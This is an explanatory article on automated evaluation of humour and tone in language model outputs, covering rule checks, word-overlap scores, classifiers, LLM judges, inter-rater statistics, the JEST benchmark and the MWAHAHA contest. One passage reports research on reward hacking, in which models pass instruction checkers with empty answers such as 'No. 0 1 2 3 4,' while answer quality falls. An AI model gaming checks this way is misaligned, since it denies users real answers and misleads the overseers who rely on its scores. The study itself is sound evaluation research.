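# Evaluating humour and other open-ended qualities in language model outputs with automated judges

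## What rules can check in a joke and what has to be judged

Automated evaluation of open-ended qualities uses software to rate properties of a text, such as its funniness or tone, that have no single right answer and depend on how readers respond. The texts usually come from a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of writing to continue a text or carry out a request. The rater is usually also a language model, called a judge. Developers use judges to compare versions of a chatbot, pick the best of several drafts and train new models. Human readers can do the same work and are the final authority on humour, but they are slow and cost money.

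A short program can check some properties of a text without a judge. It can count words, look for a required name or confirm that a reply ends with a full stop, and it returns the same answer every time. Rule-based checks like these take the least compute of any form of evaluation, so it makes sense to find out first what they can measure.

### Three responses to one headline

Suppose that a newspaper runs the headline "City library scraps late fees after 40 years", and that a developer asks a language model for a one-sentence joke about it. Here are three invented responses, each fifteen words long:

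- **The remark:** "The library will no longer charge anyone who brings a book back after its deadline."
- **The pun:** "The library dropped its late fees, and everyone in the town is fine with that."
- **The joke:** "Somewhere in Bolivia, a man with a false name and a library book starts packing."

The remark restates the news. The pun is correct, since "fine" can mean a penalty or contentment and the sentence supports both readings, but it is also the first pun anyone would think of. The joke leaves the reader to work out that a man once fled the country over an overdue book and has just heard he can come home. Tastes differ, but most readers would probably rank the joke first and the remark last, and a measure of funniness should reproduce that order.

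The developer has set five conditions: the response must have no more than 20 words, include the word "library", not copy the headline verbatim, avoid a list of worn phrases ("turns out", "walks into a bar"), and be a single sentence that ends with a full stop. A few lines of code can test all five. The remark, the pun and the joke pass every one, so by these tests the three responses are equally good.

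Researchers have built tests out of conditions like these. The best known, IFEval, dates from 2023 and combines 25 types of checkable instruction in about 500 prompts. *IndicIFEval* (2026), which extends the method to 14 Indian languages, lists the checks, which include required keywords, forbidden words, the frequency of a letter, the absence of commas and the number of bullet points. Even tests with such simple checks can contain mistakes, and *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) lists several in IFEval. One checking function could count only the letters a to z, although a prompt asked for a different symbol. Another prompt asked for the letter o at least six times, while the checker was set to require fewer than six. A third told the model to repeat a sentence full of commas and also to avoid commas.

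People have fixed those bugs, but a harder problem appeared once models did well on the test. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) found that most models had overfitted to the particular constraints in existing tests and did poorly on others. The paper introduced a successor, IFBench, with 58 new constraints.

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) showed that a response can pass IFBench without answering the request well. They gave recent models the same requests with and without the added constraint, and had three language model judges rate from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request. On one request, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a substantive explanation, which the judges rated 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model returned only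 "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The checker gave this full credit, but the judges rated it 2.00. Across the models compared, those that followed the constraints most often tended to have the lowest answer quality.

Training on the checks makes the problem worse. Yoon and colleagues trained five small model configurations with the checkers' verdicts as the reward. Average compliance on IFBench rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, but average answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. They then added a bonus for responses to which the original model assigns about the same probability when given the request alone. With this bonus, average quality was 4.59, but compliance rose only to 34.6. All of these quality scores come from language model judges, which is awkward because the appeal of rule-based checks is that they don't need such judges.

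### Scores that count words

A pass-or-fail check cannot rank three texts that all pass, but older formulas return a graded number. BLEU, which dates from 2002 and was for years the standard measure in machine translation, compares a text with a human-written reference. Suppose the newspaper's own humorist had written this line, also fifteen words long: "The library will no longer pay for its new roof with my copy of Dune." The simplest version of BLEU counts the words in a response that also occur in the reference and divides by the length of the response.

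The remark shares six words with the reference ("the", "library", "will", "no", "longer", "its"), so it scores 6/15, or 0.40. The pun shares "the", "library", "its" and "with", and scores 4/15, or 0.27. Its second "the" doesn't count because the reference has only one. The joke shares "library" and "with" and scores 2/15, or 0.13. The more common version, BLEU-4, also counts matching runs of two, three and four words and takes the geometric mean of the four results. On BLEU-4, the remark scores 0.26, and the pun and the joke score zero because neither shares three consecutive words with the reference.

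Rules can also measure word variety. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), Li, Galley and colleagues wanted to show how often the chatbots of the day fell back on "I don't know", so they divided the number of different words in a system's output by the total number of words. They called this score distinct-1 (distinct-2 does the same with pairs of words). They applied it to thousands of replies at once, but a developer can also apply it to a single reply. The remark never repeats a word and scores 15/15. The pun repeats "the" and scores 14/15. The joke uses "a" three times and scores 13/15.

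| Response | Rule checks passed | Word overlap (BLEU-1) | BLEU-4 | Word variety (distinct-1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remark | 5 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Pun | 5 of 5 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Joke | 5 of 5 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.87 |

Both scores rank the three responses in the reverse of the correct order. That reversal is a coincidence of these sentences, and a different reference would change the scores. But neither score measures whether people find a response funny.

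Larger studies support this. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a speaker who suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down and asks for something active. A model's reply that agrees and mentions a new film about Turing is sensible but gets a BLEU score of 0. The paper also compares such measures with human ratings of chatbot replies, using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. On Twitter conversations, the best word-overlap measure reached 0.36, and ROUGE, a relative of BLEU for summaries, reached only 0.12. On technical support chats, no measure had a correlation distinguishable from zero. When the human raters were split into two halves, the ratings from each half correlated at about 0.95.

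The same applies to humour in *The New Yorker*'s caption contest, where readers supply the line for a cartoon. *Predicting Winning Captions for Weekly New Yorker Comics* (2024) reports that word overlap has little to do with how good a caption is, because one drawing can have many good captions. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) reports near-zero correlations between text statistics and human ratings of short stories.

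Counting words fails to measure tone in a similar way. Suppose a customer asks why a parcel is three weeks late, and a checker requires the reply to contain at least two expressions from a list of polite ones and none from a list of rude ones. "Thank you so much for your patience, and please do feel free to keep waiting" would pass, while "That was our mistake, and a replacement leaves today" would fail, although most customers would much rather receive it. Adding "feel free to keep waiting" to the rude list would catch this sarcastic reply but not sarcasm that is worded differently.

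Tone is easier to judge than humour. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) separates constraints of logic, such as word count and keywords, from constraints of meaning. It uses tone and topic to represent meaning because they were the least subjective options. It leaves out clarity and fluency because people disagree about them too much, and they would presumably disagree even more about funniness.

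### Why a longer list of rules would not help

The obvious response is to look for better features. For puns, He, Peng and Liang (2019), in *Pun Generation with Surprise*, made about as thoughtful an attempt as anyone has. Their example is a person who has swallowed food colouring and says "I feel like I've dyed a little inside". Just before the pun word, a reader expects "died". Looking back over the whole sentence, the reader finds that "dyed" makes sense after all. To put a number on this, the team defined the surprise of the pun word in a context *c* as

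S(*c*) = −log [ p(pun word | *c*) / p(expected word | *c*) ],

with the probabilities taken from a language model. They computed S once for the two words on either side of the pun word and once for the whole sentence, and divided the first result by the second. (If either is negative, the sentence gets a fixed score of −1.) A high ratio means that the word is odd where it stands and sensible in the light of the rest.

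The ratio can help to tell a pun from a non-pun, but it is little use for telling a good pun from a poor one. In a set of 130 sentences that mixed puns with ordinary sentences, it had a correlation of 0.46 with human funniness ratings. Among the 33 puns alone the correlation was 0.26, too weak in so small a sample to rule out chance, and in a second collection of puns it was 0.08. Another feature, which measures whether different words in the sentence support the two meanings, showed the reverse pattern. It correlated with funniness among the puns (0.41) but not in the mixed set (−0.17, again within the range of chance). He and colleagues concluded that no single measure was robust across types of sentence. The ratio can't be calculated at all for the Bolivia joke, which has no pun word.

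This formula is meant to capture expectation, which is only part of what makes a text funny. To get the Bolivia joke, a reader also has to know that libraries fine people, that fines grow, and that fugitives in films go to South America under false names, none of which is in the joke's fifteen words. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) tested how well language models explain different kinds of jokes. One was about the "Tide Pod Challenge" of 2018, in which teenagers dared each other to eat laundry detergent capsules. A reader who hasn't heard of the challenge won't understand the joke. The models' explanations of topical jokes scored lower than their explanations of puns on most measures. However, these were word-overlap measures, which are described in the paper as poorly suited to the task, so the ordering is suggestive at best.

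Whether a joke is funny also depends on the audience. One entry to a 2026 humour contest, *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), learns from votes on Reddit jokes. It treats the votes as noisy signals because they are also affected by a joke's visibility and time of posting. Even without this noise, the votes would reflect what Reddit's users find funny, and other people may find different things funny.

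The effect of a feature also depends on the joke. "Bolivia" helps the joke because a specific, faraway country makes the flight vivid. Adding it to the pun ("everyone in Bolivia is fine with that") only makes the sentence confusing. A rule that rewards or penalises specific place names would therefore get one of the two responses wrong.

A rule computes a value from the text alone, but how funny a joke is also depends on the reader. Any single score for the Bolivia joke, whether from a rule or a judge, will be wrong either for the librarian who laughs or for the child who has never heard of a late fee. But a language model has been trained on a great deal of writing about libraries, fugitives and what people laugh at, and its prompt can specify the intended readers. A word counter can't use either kind of information.

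### Screening before judging

Rules are still important for removing responses that break the conditions of the task, and code applies them better than a language model. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested both on pairs of responses, where the task was to pick the one that followed an instruction more closely. When the worse response broke only a constraint on length, format or keywords, code picked correctly in 60.6% of cases and the language model QwQ-32B in 31.5%. When it broke only a constraint on style or content, code picked correctly in 13.2% and the language model in 48.1%. Random guessing would get half of the pairs right, so the scoring presumably counted ties as errors. Neither method did well on style, but the results still support using code for the first kind of constraint and the language model for the second. Combining them this way raised overall accuracy to 58.1%,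 from 48.6% for code alone and 37.4% for the language model alone.

*RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Šuppa, Ondrejová and colleagues, 2026) describes a joke-writing system that applies rules before a judge. It was entered in MWAHAHA, a contest in which systems must write jokes that refer to a given headline or contain given words. For each task, the system produces up to twelve candidates and excludes those that miss a required word, exceed the length limit or open with a cliché such as "Nothing says...". A judge then chooses from the rest. In later versions, a fixed program checked the chosen joke and sent it back for repair if it failed. The team did not find those versions' jokes any better on a sample of twelve tasks, but the sample is tiny and the versions differed in other ways too.

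Screening jokes by arbitrary conditions can discard good ones. If a developer sets a 20-word limit, the filter will reject a 21-word joke before it is judged, though it may be the funniest of the batch. The limit is worth enforcing if the text has to fit on a phone screen. Otherwise, it belongs in the instructions to the writer rather than the filter.

### Classifiers that learn from examples

Fixed programs don't have to rely on hand-written rules. Given enough jokes and non-jokes, a classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into classes) can find patterns that its makers never thought of. This line of work is some twenty years old. *Is This a Joke?* (2017), a study of Spanish tweets, describes how earlier researchers trained detectors on English one-liners. They fed features such as opposed words and negative content to two standard statistical methods, Naive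 Bayes and support vector machines, and found no significant difference between them. Shared contests on puns, irony and tweets from a comedy show followed. *SemEval-2020 Task 7* (2020) asked entrants to predict, on a scale from 0 to 3, how funny readers found a news headline after someone had replaced a word in it. Neural networks replaced hand-picked features, and scores on familiar collections became very good.

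Classifiers that recognise one kind of joke can do poorly on others. Turgeman, Shani and Shahaf (2025), in *One Joke to Rule them All?*, trained two seven-billion-parameter language models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, to classify four kinds of humour: comic questions about Amazon products, one-liners, satirical headlines, and the puns and short tales known as dad jokes. Half of each test set was humorous, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 87% and 97% on the kind of humour they were trained on, and between 51% and 75% on the others. Mistral, when trained on one-liners, scored 95% on one-liners and 51% on dad jokes. Training on three kinds and testing on the fourth helped a little in most cases, but scores on dad jokes stayed at 55% to 57%.

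The unfunny examples may explain part of the gap. Those used with the one-liners include news headlines and proverbs, so a classifier can do well by learning to recognise the style of a headline. For the dad jokes, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite real jokes to remove the humour but keep the style, which prevents that shortcut. Turgeman and colleagues point to the longer, more varied form of dad jokes as an explanation.

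Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025), in *Pun Unintended*, found a classifier relying on stock phrasing to detect puns. They trained RoBERTa, a neural network for classifying text, on a well-known collection of puns. On unseen texts from the same collection, it reached an F1 of 92.5, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed puns and false alarms. Its score fell to 64.0 and 65.7 on two sets of less familiar puns, each paired with altered versions that no longer worked. The well-known collection contains many formulas such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest". Of the 173 test texts that contained one of six stock patterns, 171 were puns, so a program could classify nearly all of them correctly from the pattern alone.

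Large language models were steadier across the three sets but made a related mistake. Zangari and Marcuzzo ruined working puns by replacing the crucial word. In one version of "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" (drag on), "dragon" became "wyvern". The models often still called the result a pun. GPT-4o, the best of the seven, correctly judged only 33% of the sentences whose new word sounded like the old one, and 59% of those in the easiest category of replacement. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and stronger models have replaced it, so these figures are dated, but they are a reason not to assume that a language model avoids shortcuts just because it is large.

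In one comparison, classifiers even beat a language model judge. *JokeEval* (Jain, 2025) trained small classifiers on about 400 machine-written jokes that people had marked as funny or not funny. The best F1 was 70.8 on new jokes from the same source, and 71.2 and 60.3 on two outside collections. The judge, Mistral 7B, scored between 33.3 and 36.8 on the machine-written jokes. Three quite different prompts gave exactly 33.3, which is what a judge would get by returning the same label for every joke, if the set is balanced and F1 averages over the two classes. So the low scores probably reflect this small, early model more than judges in general. The outside data is also flawed, since one of its "not funny" items is a plain headline about the week's best-dressed stars, which can be told from a joke without a sense of humour.

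Most of these studies share the same limit. A classifier that has learned to separate jokes from ordinary prose would reject the remark about the library and accept both the pun and the joke, but it would have no basis for ranking one above the other. *AmbiPun* (2022) used a humour classifier to rank machine-made puns and found that some of the better ones ended up below worse ones. It then used the classifier only to discard the bottom third, and picked at random from the rest. A classifier can therefore add to the screening done by rules, at least for jokes that resemble its training examples. For it to rate how funny a new kind of joke is, its developers would need new examples with graded ratings.

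### What a judge is

A judge takes its criteria in ordinary language, so a developer can change them without collecting new examples. For the library headline, the prompt might read:

> Below are a news headline and a one-sentence response. Rate how funny adults who use a public library would find the response, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). Consider whether it is surprising, whether the surprise makes sense on reflection, and whether the idea is fresh. Give your reasons in one sentence, then the number.

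The headline and one of the responses follow, and the model writes its reasons and a number. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, put the arrangement into a formula:

E ← P(*x* ⊕ *C*).

Here *x* is the text under evaluation, *C* is its context, which contains the instructions and criteria, ⊕ means joining the two in some order, P is the language model, and E is the verdict it generates. The verdict can be an absolute score, as in the library prompt, an answer to a yes-or-no question, a pairwise comparison or a choice from several options. Judges differ only in the model used, the wording of *C*, how the texts enter the prompt and how the output is processed.

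The judge in the system of Šuppa and colleagues applies a rubric of five written criteria: surprise with a clear resolution, the quality of the "benign violation", specificity, a punchy final clause, and compliance with the task's constraints. The second criterion comes from a theory that people laugh when something breaks their expectations yet seems harmless. The judge reads all the surviving candidates together and returns the number of the best one with a short justification. Three of the five criteria would probably separate the Bolivia joke from the library pun. Compliance with the constraints would not, and code could have checked it beforehand.

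The use of language models as judges took its present form around 2023. In 2022, Góes and colleagues had a language model vote on jokes while posing as readers with different personalities, a method that Jain later reused with five personas. Later work usually credits a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, which presented MT-Bench, a test in which a language model scores chatbots' answers to open-ended questions. According to Gu and colleagues, evaluators until then had to choose between experts, who could assess a whole text but were expensive and inconsistent, and formulas such as BLEU, which were fast and consistent but shallow. Training on human feedback had brought language models closer to human preferences and made them usable as raters. Within a few years, they were scoring summaries, stories and safety tests, and developers had begun to train models specifically as judges.

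The formula doesn't guarantee that the verdict matches what readers think. A model that gave every joke a 4 would satisfy it. Gu and colleagues therefore add a second formula for a reliable judge, which adds steps to the first to reduce bias, control random variation and confirm agreement with human judgment. For jokes, confirming agreement requires ratings from people who have read them.

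## Collecting human ratings to test a judge against

To test a judge of library jokes, a developer needs jokes that people have already rated. The developer runs the judge on the same jokes and compares its ratings with the human ratings. How useful the test is depends on choices made in collecting the human ratings: whose sense of humour to measure, who rates the jokes, whether they score each joke or compare jokes with each other, how many people rate each joke, and what to do when they disagree.

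### Choosing the audience and the raters

The judge's prompt for the library headline named adults who use a public library as the audience, so the human raters need to have the same audience in mind. The developer can recruit library users and ask what they find funny, or recruit people who know library users and ask what library users would find funny. The same person may answer these two questions differently. For example, a parent who doesn't find a knock-knock joke funny can still predict that a six-year-old will love it.

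Many collections of rated jokes do not specify an audience. Meaney (2020) objected in *Crossing the Line* that shared contests on humour average the ratings of whoever rated a text, although age and background affect what people find funny. She proposed recording who the raters are so that researchers can group the ratings. The organisers of the HaHackathon contest, described in *SemEval 2021 Task 7* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2021), had 20 people aged 18 to 70 rate each of 10,000 short texts.

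Ratings from one audience may be a poor guide to another's. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* found that models of one group's preferences carried over only partly to other groups. The team had hoped to learn the contest voters' tastes from a trial round, but the schedule didn't allow it, so they used votes from their own joke-rating website instead.

The next choice is between expert and ordinary raters. Toplyn and Amir (2026), in *JEST*, make the fullest case for experts. They wanted to know how funny "typical American adults" would find 80 short texts. They thought laughter from live audiences would be the best measure, but getting it would have meant performing every text, in different orders, to many audiences of hundreds of people. Instead, they hired seven people with a combined 120 years of experience writing jokes for American television, who had spent their careers choosing jokes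 for a mass audience and hearing whether studio audiences laughed.

Toplyn and Amir also cite research in which non-experts were poor judges of creative work, machine-written text and transcripts of stand-up comedy. They add that crowd workers' ratings depend heavily on what the workers know and on their political leanings. Last, they cite evidence that professional comedians' brains differ in structure and activity from other people's. This evidence is weaker, because it suggests that comedians process humour differently but not that they are better at predicting what others will laugh at.

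The first argument against expert raters is that they are not the audience. A comedy writer can wrongly predict that a library user will laugh at the Bolivia joke, but the user can't be mistaken about whether they laughed. Comedians also have a reputation as harsh critics, as Toplyn and Amir acknowledge. On their scale from 0 to 3, the two strictest writers gave average ratings of 0.35 and 0.51, and the most generous gave 1.74. All seven writers answered the same question about the same audience, typical American adults, so personal taste alone can't explain these gaps. Some writers must have misjudged that audience or understood the scale differently.

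Researchers can use captions from *The New Yorker*'s caption contest to test how well a model's preferences match people's. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* reports a model that ranked captions with 82.4% accuracy. The paper describes this as equal to world-renowned experts, which would mean that those experts were also wrong in about one case in six.

For a product with ordinary users, a sensible compromise is to have ordinary readers rate most of the texts and experts rate a sample of those texts. If the two groups agree on the sample, the developer can use whichever group is cheaper. Toplyn and Amir plan to collect crowd ratings of their 80 texts, which would allow this comparison.

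### What to ask, how many to ask, and what to do about disagreement

JEST uses absolute scores, where 0 means no reaction, 1 a smile, 2 a chuckle and 3 a laugh. This suits its purpose of helping a chatbot decide how to react when a user makes a joke. A developer who only needs to know which of two chatbots is funnier can ask for pairwise comparisons instead. But the better of two jokes may still be bad, so the website behind *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* let voters answer that both jokes were good or that both were bad.

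With a fixed budget, having more raters per text means having fewer texts. Seven ratings for each of 80 texts makes 560 ratings, enough to give about 187 texts three ratings each instead. More raters make the average steadier and show how far people differ, while more texts show whether the judge works on different kinds of joke. Toplyn and Amir kept the set to 80 texts so that one person could rate it in a single session without tiring. Because every writer rated every text, they could tell whether a low score came from a strict rater or a weak joke. This is harder when each text goes to a different handful of people, as usually happens in crowdsourcing. Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, for example, published a collection in 2018 of 27,000 Spanish tweets with about four ratings each, gathered from 1,300 internet users.

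Averaging people's ratings hides useful information about how much they disagree. Suppose ten library users rate the Bolivia joke from 0 to 3. Five give it a 3 because they love it, and five give it a 0 because they don't follow it. The same ten people rate the pun, and five give it a 1 and five a 2. Both average 1.5. A judge that returned 1.5 for both would match the averages, but its rating of the Bolivia joke would be far from what any of the ten thought.

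An alternative is to have systems predict disagreement between raters. Entrants in HaHackathon had to predict whether a text's ratings varied by more than a set amount. Meaney, Wilson and colleagues report that this was harder for systems than telling humorous texts from others.

Researchers can also leave out texts that raters disagree about. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026, *Does Bigger Mean Funnier?*) had five versions of the language model Qwen3, from 8 to 235 billion parameters, write jokes on 50 themes. Across all themes, human raters showed no significant preference for any size. On the themes where the raters agreed, they preferred the largest model (p = 0.039). Leaving out disputed texts can reveal a difference that noise had hidden, though this one is only just significant. It also makes the test easier than the judge's actual task, because users will still tell the chatbot jokes that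 people disagree about.

Whichever option the developer prefers, it is best to store every individual rating, because nobody can recover the individual ratings from an average.

### Measuring agreement between raters

Before comparing a judge with human raters, the developer should measure how much the raters agree with each other. If their ratings are mostly noise, no judge can match them well. Several statistics measure agreement, but none captures every aspect of it.

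**Percentage agreement** is the share of texts to which raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't account for how often raters would agree by chance. Suppose two raters each label 100 library jokes as funny or unfunny, and each calls 90 of them unfunny. If they had picked their ten funny jokes at random, they would both say "unfunny" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the jokes and both say "funny" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on about 82 jokes by chance.

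**Cohen's kappa** corrects for this. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the two raters agree on 82 of the 100 jokes, kappa is (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0. If they agree on 90, it is 0.44. If each rater had called half the jokes funny, chance agreement would be only 0.50, and agreeing on 82 jokes would give a kappa of 0.64. Kappas from two collections are therefore hard to compare if one has a much larger share of funny jokes than the other.

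Plain kappa also treats all disagreements alike. On a scale from 0 to 3, it makes no difference whether the second rater answers a 3 with a 2 or with a 0. **Quadratic-weighted kappa** uses the squared gap between the two ratings:

κ_w = 1 − (average squared gap observed) / (average squared gap expected by chance).

A gap of three levels now counts nine times as much as a gap of one. However, raters who agree about the extremes can get a high value even if they agree about little in between.

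Cohen's kappa compares two raters. **Krippendorff's alpha** works for any number of them and tolerates missing ratings. It has a similar form,

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed between ratings of the same text, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the ratings among the texts. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings, and the ordinal version uses their order on the scale. A single alpha doesn't reveal why raters disagree. Two people who rank jokes identically will have a lower alpha if one is much stricter, and so will two equally strict people with different tastes.

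The **intraclass correlation** separates the variance of the ratings into a part due to the texts (*V*ₜ), a part due to some raters being stricter than others (*V*ᵣ) and a remainder that includes differences in taste (*V*ₑ). A common version, ICC(2,*k*), estimates the reliability of the average of *k* raters:

ICC(2,*k*) = *V*ₜ / (*V*ₜ + (*V*ᵣ + *V*ₑ)/*k*).

As *k* grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks, and the value approaches 1 even if individual raters agree poorly. A high value is therefore weak evidence that any two readers would laugh at the same joke. The value also depends on the mix of texts, since adding some obvious non-jokes increases *V*ₜ.

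**Rank correlation**, usually Spearman's ρ, compares only the order in which two raters put the texts. A judge whose ratings are all one point too high can still have a perfect rank correlation. This doesn't matter to a developer choosing the best of twelve drafts, but it is a serious problem for a chatbot that has to decide whether to laugh at a joke.

None of these statistics measures validity. Two raters who both assume that longer jokes are funnier will agree very well.

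Agreement between raters on humour tends to be moderate. Castro and colleagues report an alpha of 0.57 for their Spanish tweets. For a collection of puns, *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* cites a score of 0.49 on Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters.

### JEST: seven joke writers and 80 texts

Each text in the JEST benchmark has two sentences, a plain opening and a response to it. Toplyn and Amir had GPT-5 write 280 openings of the kind a friend might mention after skimming the news, and chose 80. Most of the responses came from Witscript, Toplyn's own joke-writing program. One opening is about pyjamas that look like office clothes, and the response is that you can now get fired and go straight back to bed. For the unfunny texts, GPT-5.1 continued the opening as a news story or anecdote, in about as many words as Witscript used. Toplyn and Amir paired openings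 and responses into 91 texts, rated them, replaced a few responses and kept 80. They expected about a quarter of the texts to fall at each level of the rating scale.

The seven writers earned $50 each and worked alone, without knowing where the texts came from. All of them read the texts in the same random order, so if they became tired or bored towards the end, the effect on their ratings would look like agreement.

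All seven writers gave the same rating to only 20% of the texts, and alpha was 0.40. Rank correlations between pairs of writers ranged from 0.24 to 0.77. Yet the intraclass correlation was 0.82, which Toplyn and Amir describe as high reliability.

The two results are consistent, because alpha describes individual writers and this intraclass correlation describes the average of all seven. Rearranging the formula for ICC(2,*k*) gives the reliability of a single writer as 0.82 / (7 − 6 × 0.82), or about 0.39, which is almost the same as alpha. Averaging seven ratings cancels out much of the disagreement, so the panel's average is fairly stable even though any one writer is an unreliable guide to the others. The relevant figure is 0.82 for a developer who wants a single number for each joke, but 0.40 better indicates how predictable one reader's reaction is.

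#### Keeping three of the seven

The official ratings use only three of the writers. Toplyn and Amir kept those whose ratings were spread most evenly over the four levels, and took the median of the three for each text. This improved every measure of agreement:

| Measure | All seven writers | The three kept |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha (ordinal) | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Intraclass correlation of the average | 0.82 | 0.87 |
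| All ratings identical | 20% | 41% |
| All ratings within one point | 35% | 78% |
| Average rank correlation between pairs | 0.50 | 0.72 |

There are reasons to do this, since a writer who gives almost everything a 0 provides little information about which jokes are better, and a test needs examples at every level. But some of the improvement comes from the selection itself. Three people are more likely to be unanimous than seven, and the three kept were the ones whose ratings correlated most strongly with each other. If three writers agreed only as well as the seven did on average, the intraclass correlation of their mean rating would be about 0.66, not 0.87. Three new joke writers might well come closer to the lower figure. Choosing the raters using half of the texts and measuring their agreement on the other half would give a fairer estimate.

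The selection also changed what the benchmark counts as funny. By majority vote, the full group of seven writers rated 41% of the texts "not funny" and 18% "very funny". With three writers, the figures were 25% and 35%. Toplyn and Amir also prefer the generous writers because they think a chatbot should be agreeable and that it is better for it to laugh too much than too little. That is a reasonable aim for a product, but it doesn't show which writers were right about what American adults find funny, which only an audience could settle.

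In their defence, Toplyn and Amir point out that the order of the texts hardly changed, since the average ratings from the three raters and from all seven had a rank correlation of 0.95. But the three are among the seven, so both averages include their ratings. A correlation between the three and the other four would be more informative.

#### What the judges' scores mean

In March 2026, Toplyn and Amir gave the 80 texts to seven models of OpenAI's GPT-5 family. In the prompt, they named the audience, described the four levels in much the same words as the writers had seen, and asked only for a number. They included no examples or theory of humour.

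| Judge | Weighted kappa (95% interval) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.29 (0.17 to 0.41) | 0.52 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.66) | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-pro | 0.66 (0.53 to 0.76) | 0.66 |
| GPT-5-codex | 0.69 (0.56 to 0.79) | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 0.73 (0.63 to 0.80) | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.73 (0.63 to 0.80) | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.74 (0.64 to 0.81) | 0.78 |

Five of the seven models have a kappa above 0.60, which by a common convention counts as "substantial" agreement. The smallest model is clearly worse than the rest. It helps to report both statistics because GPT-5-mini ordered the texts nearly as well as the leading models, but its ratings were further from the writers' level. Toplyn and Amir recommend GPT-5.1 and suggest that GPT-5-pro may "overthink the joke". With only 80 texts, though, the intervals of the top five models overlap so much that their order could easily be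 due to chance.

A larger problem is that the unfunny texts came from a different source. They match the jokes in length but read like news stories, so a judge might pick them out by style, as the one-liner classifiers may have done, even if it can't distinguish better jokes from worse ones.

According to the three writers' majority ratings, about 20 of the 80 texts are at level 0, 16 at level 1, 16 at level 2 and 28 at level 3. Suppose that the 20 at level 0 are the plain texts, and that a judge gives each of them a 0 and every joke a 2. The judge would be exactly right on 36 texts and one level out on the other 44, so its average squared gap would be 44/80, or 0.55. The average squared gap expected by chance is 2.20, so the judge's weighted kappa would be 1 − 0.55/2.20 = 0.75. Its rank correlation would be 0.78.

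This imaginary judge can't tell a weak joke from an excellent one, yet its figures match those of GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 may well rank jokes sensibly, but we can't tell from the overall kappa whether it does. The simplest check would be to recalculate agreement on the 60 jokes alone, where the imaginary judge's kappa would fall to 0. For the same reason, a judge tested on the library headline should have to rank many jokes and puns against each other, with only a few plain remarks among them.

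### MWAHAHA: votes on pairs of jokes

The MWAHAHA contest (2025), short for "Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate", collected human judgments on a larger scale and in a different form. It asked for jokes on given headlines or words, in English, Spanish and Chinese, and for captions of up to 20 words for animated images. The headlines were recent and the given words rarely occur together, which made it hard to copy a joke from the internet. The organisers released no rated examples, so entrants had to find their own evidence of what people would like.

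Voters saw two jokes written for the same headline or words and chose the funnier. The organisers opened the voting page to anyone on the internet, and they also paid raters from the recruitment site Prolific, according to the MWAHAHA results page. Chiruzzo (2026), in *Submission List, Annotation, and Paper Submission*, told entrants that they could not vote and gave 21 February 2026 as the end of voting. Using volunteers and paid raters defines the audience much more loosely than "typical American adults" does, but it avoids relying on a few experts to guess what other people like.

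The organisers used a Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into ratings, where the difference between two systems' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. On the usual scale, a system with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of the time. To estimate the margin of error, the organisers repeatedly resampled the votes at random and recalculated the ratings. They ranked each system by how many others were significantly better, so several systems could share a rank.

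The contest's overview paper, *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026), reports that 37 teams submitted systems and that the organisers' baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a simple prompt, tied for first place in every subtask. Most of the elaborate systems scored only slightly higher than the baseline, with overlapping intervals. When an entrant, Barzel (2026), asked in *Clarification Regarding Competition Ranking* whether the team had come third or fourth, an organiser replied that it had tied for first with eight other systems, one of which was the baseline. The system described in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* was rated 1041 in English, with an interval from 1009 to 1064, and officially shared first place with the baseline.

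The ranking rule may have produced more ties than necessary. The organisers' *Results of the Eval Trial phase* (2025) counted one system as significantly better than another only if their 95% intervals did not overlap, but a direct test can find a significant difference even when the intervals overlap slightly. In the trial round, the baseline and a system 56 points below it shared second place in English, although a gap of that size would mean the higher-rated system won about 58% of the time. Some ratings were also very uncertain. The lowest-rated Spanish system was rated 340, with an interval from −1445 to 455.

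The contest data has an advantage over JEST for testing a judge. Every comparison is between two attempts at a joke for the same prompt, so a judge gets no credit for recognising plain news prose. The organisers have released the evaluation data, so a developer can have a judge vote on the same pairs. However, the developer can't use the human ranking to check the order in which the judge puts the nine leading systems.

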